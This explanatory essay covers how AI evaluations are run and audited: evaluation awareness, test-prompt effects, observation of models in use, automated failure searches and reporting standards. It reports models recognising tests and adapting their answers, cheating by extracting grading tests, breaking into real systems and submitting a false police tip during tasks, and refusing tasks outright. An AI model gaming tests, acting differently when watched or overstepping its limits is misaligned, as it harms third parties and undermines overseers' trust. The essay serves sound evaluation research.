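Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or internal activations. In June 2025, Apollo Research found that models mentioned being tested and acted on that belief in under 1% of runs. But most frontier models already checked the size of the file that supposedly held the replacement model. Early versions of the scenario used files far too small to hold one, so Apollo had to correct the sizes. It also had to correct the dates.

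Later figures are higher. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025), gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Apollo Research later reported that reasoning of this kind increased in OpenAI's o3 and its successors during the training that makes them more capable. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported a rate of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, while three earlier models had rates between 32% and 36%.

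These numbers don't form a single trend because they measure different things. The earlier figures count written remarks about a test, while the 43% is the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, based on the model's internal activations. The rate of written remarks also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked on a test in under 1.1% of replies to the generic prompts and in 42% to 65% of replies to the two executive-assistant prompts. The executive-assistant prompts gave the model a private scratchpad, so part of the difference may be that it had somewhere to write such a remark.

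As cheema complains, readers can't tell from Anthropic's figure whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers need an experiment to find that out.

### Telling models about the test

Researchers can run such an experiment by telling the model about the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. A short system-style message preceded each request, either alone or with one of four added notes. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, averaged over the models and languages.

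| Added note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

With the plain statement, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%, so some of the change was indiscriminate caution.

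These figures measure how often models refuse after someone tells them about a test, not how often they notice a test unprompted or how they behave when they do. A model might also take a mention of the safety team as a request to be careful, in which case the experiment partly measures compliance with that request. The same applies to the exam-style wording that Ahmed and colleagues used, which improved the form of replies but not their substance. The models were moderately sized (24 to 72 billion parameters) and ran without step-by-step reasoning. The language model that labelled refusals agreed well with native speakers in every Indian language except Telugu.

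A small test found a larger effect in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task with a tempting shortcut. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other planted temptations, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. This would make sense if the model recognises planted temptations, though peralice calls the work tentative and tested the added line in only one environment.

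Both experiments fit the older view that models behave better when they are aware of a test. Hobbhahn reported that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. More recent results fit this view less well. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini recognised scenarios as artificial and sometimes behaved worse. When it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking challenge, it did more unethical things, apparently because it treated them as the solution.

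In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised scores, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered them.

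This seems to conflict with Garg's results, but the cues were different. The strongest note in Garg's experiment mentioned a safety evaluation, which revealed the test's purpose. The line that peralice used, about measuring "agent behaviour", gave at least a hint. A model told only that it is being tested has to guess the purpose. Suppose the web shop's agent finds a notice that forbids restarting the payment system without approval. It will stop and ask if it infers that the test is about caution, but it may look for a way around the notice if it infers that the test is about persistence.

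Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which supports this account. But their main comparison depends on how well they matched the tests with real use. Test designers tend to choose hard cases, and if the real decisions were easier, models would do better on those decisions even if they didn't recognize the tests as tests.

A month later, on 3 December 2026, OpenAI published a broader statement about its methods, *How we measure alignment* (2026), which describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that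 a model trying to do this may still guess wrongly what evaluators expect, so testers can't assume that test results are too favourable.

### Why a prompt without a nudge is still not natural

Removing the nudge leaves the rest of the scenario in place. The generic prompt without pressure phrases, which produced Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest rate of misalignment, still told the model to proceed "without hesitation or qualification". With the executive-assistant prompt, the model mentioned a test in 42% of replies even without the phrases. The tasks were also unusual, since real assistants rarely get a chance to copy themselves.

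Testers can correct details that reveal that a scenario is a test, as Apollo did with its file sizes, but only when they know which details a model has noticed. Models may also recognise common features of published tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found a small effect from a tag name that earlier alignment research had often used for the model's private reasoning. A model trained on descriptions of such tests might treat the tag as a sign that it is being tested.

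It is also hard to check whether a scenario is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of realism needs data from deployment to validate it. For example, a tester might train a detector to find signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations. The tester would have to compare a low reading with readings from deployment to know whether the model mistook the test for real work.

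*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes another approach, in which testers take anonymised conversations from a recent deployment, keep the beginning of each fixed and see what a new model does next. The requests are real, so they contain no planted memo or invented goal. But people made them to an earlier model, and they may include few situations in which scheming would help. A low rate of misbehaviour in this test is good evidence about ordinary use but much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, which is why testers began building artificial scenarios.

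## Observation of models in open-ended work and in use

Testers can give a model ordinary work, let it choose how to do it and read what it did, so they don't have to invent a scenario. Suppose the owner of the web shop goes through a month of her agent's logs and finds that it once refunded a customer without asking her. No tester had to anticipate this, and the customer was real. But she can't tell what made the agent do it, because nobody ran the same conversation with a different prompt. She also doesn't know how many customers had asked for a refund, or whether a sensible refund should count as misbehaviour.

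### What 6,390 transcripts contained

Reading transcripts can show whether a failed run was a real attempt. UK AISI gave nine models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, and each attempted every task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models worked in a ReAct scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and could submit any number of flags. Whenever a reply contained no tool call, the software prompted the model to continue.

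The table shows the main signs of trouble. The letters stand for two unnamed developers, and higher numbers mean newer models.

| Sign of trouble | Model | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal throughout the attempt | B4 | about 30% of attempts |
| Warning about the developer's usage policy | B5 | 31% of attempts |
| Too few tool calls | B1, B2, B3 | under 75% of messages had one, where nearly all should |
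| Calling the task impossible, asking for help or telling the user what to do | B1, B2, B3 | 20–60% of messages, on ten unsolved tasks |

When B4 refused, it sent about 800 messages per attempt, nearly all versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent this sentence through the tool for submitting flags, so the software marked it as a wrong flag and prompted for another. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The other B models mostly gave up more gradually. The tools worked, since the logs contained very few calls that the software couldn't parse.

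UK AISI counted these signs but did not work out what share of the failures they caused. This would be difficult for the models that gave up gradually, because a model that stops using its tools may already have been stuck. To find out whether giving up caused the failure, a tester would have to rerun the tasks with a different version of the prompt that tells the model to continue.

B4 is a clearer case because when it refused, it did not try the task at all. UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 refused three attempts in ten on every task, it still had seven attempts at each, and its score would barely fall. If it refused every attempt at 21 of the 71 tasks, all 21 would count as beyond its ability, and it could not score above about 70%. The refusals were probably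 concentrated on certain tasks to some extent. B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of ten tasks that no model solved. UK AISI concluded that it could not judge whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

The two newest models, A4 and B5, each solved 55% of the tasks, the best result in the study. A check of individual messages found almost no refusals or requests for help from either model, but a search of whole transcripts found the policy warnings in B5's. The two methods give different pictures of B5, but they can both be right because one warning among hundreds of messages hardly affects a percentage calculated over all messages.

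Transcripts can also expose false successes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's time horizon estimate for the model depended heavily on how METR detected such runs and whether it counted them. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so even this unrequested behaviour may depend partly on the protocol.

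### Work without a checkable answer

A program can score whether a model captured the flag in a security challenge, but it can't score the quality of a research plan. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's results on both kinds of work. On tasks with checkable answers, models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

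The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one task, a model designed a new evaluation for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance.

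The models may simply be worse at open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, so developers can easily reward correct ones in training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such a check. This is a good reason to expect a real gap in ability, though the finding doesn't measure one.

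Models may also have the skills but choose a poor approach. METR (2026) saw something like this in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A tester could rerun that task and name the right measure in the prompt. If the model then did well, that would suggest it could do the analysis and had only chosen badly. But choosing what to measure is a large part of research, so the higher score would partly reflect help with the skill the task was meant to test.

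The problem may also lie in the grading. METR's staff know what they need, but there are few of them and they may share tastes that other researchers don't. Their judgment would be stronger evidence if evaluations designed by people, mixed in without labels, usually met the same standard. METR (2026) has also tested models on conceptual arguments that come with ratings. A model that disagrees with a rating loses credit even if the rating is wrong.

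These explanations could all be partly true, but the results can't show how much each contributes. The Mythos 5 result comes closest to identifying what went wrong, but it concerns one model and one task. METR had only a few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new suite are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

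Matching the two kinds of task by length would not make the comparison fair either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. If the relationship between human time and difficulty is this uneven among software tasks, a research plan and a repair that each take a person ten hours may differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

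Records of ordinary use agree with the judgement tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also describes calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After an adjustment, Naam estimated the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate to be about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. It is believable that models do less well on real work, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Employees may hand over their messiest jobs or describe them badly, and they decide what counts as success. None of this would happen in a test that gives every model the same clear instructions and scores the results with the same program.

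### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that scores agents on broad assignments without an answer key. An agent receives a real project of the kind that clients pay freelancers to do, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

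The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A rise this large is strong evidence that agents can now do much more paid work from start to finish. The underlying skills need not have grown sixteenfold, because a project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be acceptable, and an agent gets each part right independently with probability q. The pass rate is then q¹⁰. An agent that gets 69% of the parts right passes about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets 92% right passes a little over 40%. Real projects are not so regular, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in each part can raise the pass rate many times over.

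As in any other test, the cause of a failure is ambiguous. The judges may reject a video because the agent can't edit well, because it misread the client's brief, or because the file won't open. Part of the rise may also come from the protocol, since the two scores belong to different agents and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Unlike in METR's judgement tasks, the judges don't have to decide in the abstract how good the work should be, because they can compare it with a professional's version of the same project.

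### Actions that no prompt requested

Models left to choose their own actions sometimes do things that no tester planned for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
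- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted an invented tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule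 out submitting forms.

No prompt had asked for a false tip, so this case is better evidence of a propensity than scheming that occurs under the instruction "Nothing else matters". But the prompt still influenced the behavior. It told the model to carry out a task on whatever page came up, and its list of forbidden actions may have suggested that everything else was allowed. The case shows that Haiku 4.5 can fail to distinguish a made-up homicide tip from a made-up search query. It doesn't show how the model would behave if a person asked it for help with the same page.

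It also provides almost no evidence about frequency. Estimating a rate requires counts of the actions and of the occasions on which the model could have taken them, and both are uncertain here. The tip was submitted on 18 July, and the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, so other cases may have gone unnoticed.

A more serious set of incidents shows how much the apparent rate of a behavior depends on which transcripts are counted. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it open. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million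 transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

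| What was counted | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident | not given | about 80% |

The lowest rate is nearly meaningless because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The highest rate comes from a situation that Anthropic built to resemble one known failure, so it can't be a rate for ordinary work either. AISI's 21% is the most informative figure, but it applies only to Mythos 5 on that challenge, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

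A real transcript also shows only one of the ways a run could have gone. In one incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic then restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, a method called resampling, and it carried on with the attack most of the time, so the good ending may have been luck. Resampling can also supply the comparison that observation lacks. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcripts and checked whether the models' actions changed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

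The resampling also undermined Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what they had written in their reasoning. It later withdrew this claim, partly because Mythos 5 was much more likely to interpret the same outputs as signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation. Transcripts reliably record an agent's actions but are much weaker evidence of its reasons for taking them.

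Observation uncovered severe misbehaviour that Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed. The audits missed it because nobody had thought to test a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

### Letting a model search for revealing tasks

Waiting for incidents is slow and can hurt people, so researchers have automated the search for failures. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built a system that writes new tasks in ordinary language and looks for those a model systematically fails. It found hundreds of such tasks, about ten times as many as earlier work. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet associated quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's o3-mini was prone to making things up when fabrications were repeated in its context.

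Current auditing tools do something similar with conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and supplies simulated tools, the tested model responds, and another model judges the transcript. A tester can describe a concern in a few sentences and get many long conversations about it that would take people weeks to write.

One objection is that the searching model does the prompting. If it presses harder when the tested model hesitates, or gradually builds a story in which deception looks like the only option, it has in effect written a goal nudge. The tested model may then have had very little freedom by the time it misbehaved, even though the tester gave the searching model an open-ended assignment.

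Selection makes this worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand. A search of n independent conversations finds at least one case with probability

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This probability is 63% for a thousand conversations and over 99% for five thousand. A search that adapts to what it finds needs fewer conversations. A large enough search will therefore almost always find something. The number of cases it reports depends on the length of the search and the searcher's skill, as well as on the tested model.

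The objection is right about rates, but the findings are still useful. Real users also pressure the model, repeat themselves and tell misleading stories, and a model that yields to another model will probably yield to some of them. The finding about o3-mini is useful because it identifies a trigger, repeated fabrications, that a tester can add or remove in a controlled experiment. To check whether the searcher caused the behaviour, a tester could replay a conversation with neutral versions of the turns that pressure the model, then try the same situation in wording the search had not tuned.

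Anthropic gives its own case studies this more modest role, presenting them as concrete starting points from which developers can measure similar failures. The cases include agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic treated the cybersecurity incidents the same way, adding a deliberately misconfigured security exercise to its pre-release tests. In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. However, they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls sampling behaviour with tools like Petri the simpler part of studying propensity, since models that recognise a test can choose to behave better. As an alternative, METR is considering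 having companies track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use.

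## Audits of published evaluations and the rules evaluators follow

Instructions, scaffolds and token budgets can each move a score by tens of points, so a published score means little unless the testers say which ones they used. Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often academic papers report these settings, and how far the tested models trailed the best ones available. An audit like this can show what a body of research leaves out, but it can't show what the scores would have been under a better protocol because it doesn't run any models.

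### How the audit worked

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. Most of these were in medicine or in a mixed category outside the five fields the researchers had chosen (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning). Software could read the full text of only about a quarter of them. In two large topic areas, the search found only an estimated 60% of the relevant papers.

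The researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far behind a paper was. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

If a paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9, its gap would be 7.9 points. The median gap across the 12,668 papers with a scored model was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over much the same period, so the models researchers tested were also improving, but only about two thirds as fast.

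The growth was uneven. The median fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for those from 2024, then rose to 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. It probably dipped because GPT-4, the most common choice in 2024, stayed at or near the top for a long time.

### A gap that depends on guessed dates

More than four fifths of the papers with readable text don't give the date of the test. For these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test was run 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The median depends heavily on this assumption. It rises to 14.84 points if they assume the day of publication instead, and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year before publication. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a scored model, the median is 3.52.

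I think the smaller figure deserves at least as much weight as the headline. The 180 days approximate the time from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit, so the assumption dates many tests too late, when better models had already come out. However, the papers that give dates are not a random sample. In medicine 28% of papers give a date, compared with 5% in coding, and researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model. The gap was positive in every field and under every assumption about dates, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

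The audit also guessed that papers saying only "ChatGPT" had used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. The full text of 189 such papers named the model, and the guess had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Excluding all papers that mention an unspecified ChatGPT gives a median of 7.49. Assuming instead that "ChatGPT" always means the best model the product offered on any plan lowers the median to 2.21, but that is surely too generous to authors who used the free version.

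### Older models, lower tiers and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor call the whole problem a "publication elicitation gap" and divide it into older models, lower-tier models and unreported settings. Strictly, an elicitation gap is the difference between one model's results under two protocols, so only the unreported settings concern elicitation. The 10.45 points don't include them, because the index gives each model a fixed score however the evaluators prompted it.

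A paper has a tier gap if it tested, say, GPT-4o mini when the stronger GPT-4o was already available. The median gap was 12.63 points across 4,014 papers, but it had to be positive because the definition counts only papers for which a better sibling model was available. In 2,588 of these papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the median mostly reflects the difference between those two models.

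The findings on settings come from the full texts and don't depend on the index.

| What the paper states | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The table measures whether readers can tell which settings were used, not whether those settings were good choices. A team may have used high reasoning effort without mentioning it, and a reported setting may still be a bad choice. Selective journals seem to report more. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals, where 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

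An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" cannot tell that the test used a small model with reasoning off. The estimate relies on 231 hand-labelled papers, and it would be 50.2% using only one coder's labels or 58.6% using only the other's.

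None of this shows that any result is wrong, and a hospital that uses GPT-4o mini still needs a study of that model. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that being behind the frontier doesn't make a finding false. They tested whether papers with negative conclusions were further behind than papers with positive ones, as one might expect if old models were producing many false negative findings, and found no significant difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). This is only weak reassurance, because they didn't rerun any of the studies with a better model.

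One illustration of how much settings might matter multiplies nine separate losses on SWE-bench Verified, which takes a score of 80.8% down to 9.9%. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because six of the losses are interpolated from other comparisons and the three measured ones also involve a change of model. Multiplying also assumes that the losses are independent, but a better scaffold can make up for a weaker prompt.

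### Who has to follow which rules

Better reporting would show readers how testers elicited a model, but not whether they tried hard enough. Several organisations have written rules about how hard testers should try. The European Union's rules are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one chapter of a longer code on general-purpose AI. In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a draft in January 2026 and describes it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

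| Rules | Written for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's checklist | Its own research teams, with an invitation to others | Internal practice |
| METR's guidelines | Developers and evaluators testing for dangerous autonomous abilities | None; METR calls them an early working draft |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding law |
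| NIST's draft | Technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI | Voluntary |

The European code comes closest to an obligation. The European Commission calls it voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code, but it must comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026. A university group testing a chatbot on exam questions has no such duty to comply. The drafters of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, as they explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

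### How much elicitation is enough

UK AISI's checklist mostly covers how to run elicitation as an experiment. Researchers choose a baseline, decide on the analysis, run a pilot and keep test data out of the tuning. They also report failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist's standard for effort is that researchers fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that could help. AISI admits that elicitation is partly a craft, and that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

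METR's guidelines let evaluators count some failed runs as successes if the failures were spurious, so evaluators can stop before they have fixed everything. METR warns that an evaluator who mislabels a real failure as spurious will overestimate the model. METR wrote the guidelines for tests of autonomy but thinks they could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model is able to do.

The European code sets a higher standard, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, summarises the relevant appendix in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), its comparison of developers. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The code defines the state of the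 art as the forefront of research "that goes beyond best practice". No fixed list of techniques can meet that definition for long. This is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

Another difficulty is that the code defines elicitation to cover work that enhances a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". This is the usual meaning for capabilities, but it is risky for propensities because trying to enhance a tendency can create it, as with the goal nudges. The code partly addresses this elsewhere. Its list of ways to show that a result is sound includes repeating the test under different conditions, such as with prompts of different strengths, and recording how the test environment differs from the real world.

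NIST's draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guidance partly on this draft. The Network recommends always scoring every model the same way, but whether prompts should also be identical depends on the evaluation's purpose. This is compatible with the earlier argument for standardised prompts when the aim is to compare models.

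### What maximal elicitation costs

Careful elicitation uses up test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, looking closely at 2 to 5 items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. Suppose a tester has 200 tasks like the broken web shop and uses 4 to explore, 150 to tune and 46 for the result. With one attempt per task and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

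1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46) ≈ 14 points

It would be 7 with all 200 tasks. The tester gets a better prompt and a fairer estimate of its effect, but a much less precise score. The Network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a tester with thousands of tasks can keep most of them for the final score.

Tuning also accounts for most of the cost. AISI paid about $10 for an average long cybersecurity run. At that price, trying 12 prompts once on each of the 150 tuning tasks costs $18,000, while five final attempts at each of the other 46 tasks cost $2,300. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that without grants for model access, only a few well-funded groups close to the industry will be able to test the best models properly.

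Even a tester who can afford it may be unable to repeat someone else's result. Companies that host the same model may run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter text limit, and replies vary even when the tester sets the sampling temperature to zero. A prompt tuned over weeks for one model may be useless for its successor, so testers then have to tune a new one.

Elicitation effort also differs between models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation in their tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, but the institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those five developers may have done some without publishing it, and all eight models are now old, but nobody could have compared the models' safety results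 on equal terms.

The three that did report used different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 in its cybersecurity tests. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 72% in 12 and over 99% in 50. Fifty attempts may be the realistic choice for an attacker who can retry at will, but readers can't compare the results unless they know the number. A company can make comparison easier by reporting the score under a common protocol next to its best one, or scores across a range of budgets, as AISI recommends.

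### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting standard called VERSIO-AI, now in version 1.2 and open for comment. It has 13 items in four groups:

- the exact model version, how the testers reached it and the dates of the test;
- why they chose that tier of model, what kind of claim they are making (about the best available AI, about AI in ordinary use or about one tier), and what they compared it with;
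- reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy;
- sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Three of these form a core: the model version, the kind of claim and, where it applies, the reasoning mode. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of them. Reporting all three takes about two sentences, which is little work. But the separate specification for VERSIO-AI lists a missing model version or a missing date as the grounds for rejection, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. I would keep the date, because they had to guess it for most papers in their own audit, and the guess changed the median gap by a factor of up to four.

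The checklist also omits parts of an evaluation where many of the largest errors in this field arise. None of the 13 titles mentions the scoring rule, although a program that takes the last number in a reply, or a lenient model judge, can change a result more than the prompt does. The titles also don't mention the token limit on a whole run, the number of prompts the testers tried, or whether the model's safeguards were on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers most of these. Besides its advice on model judges, it tells evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as the ones they kept, and to state whether safeguards were on.

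### An adequate report of one score

Put together, the two sets of advice lead to something like this invented report on the 200 web-shop tasks:

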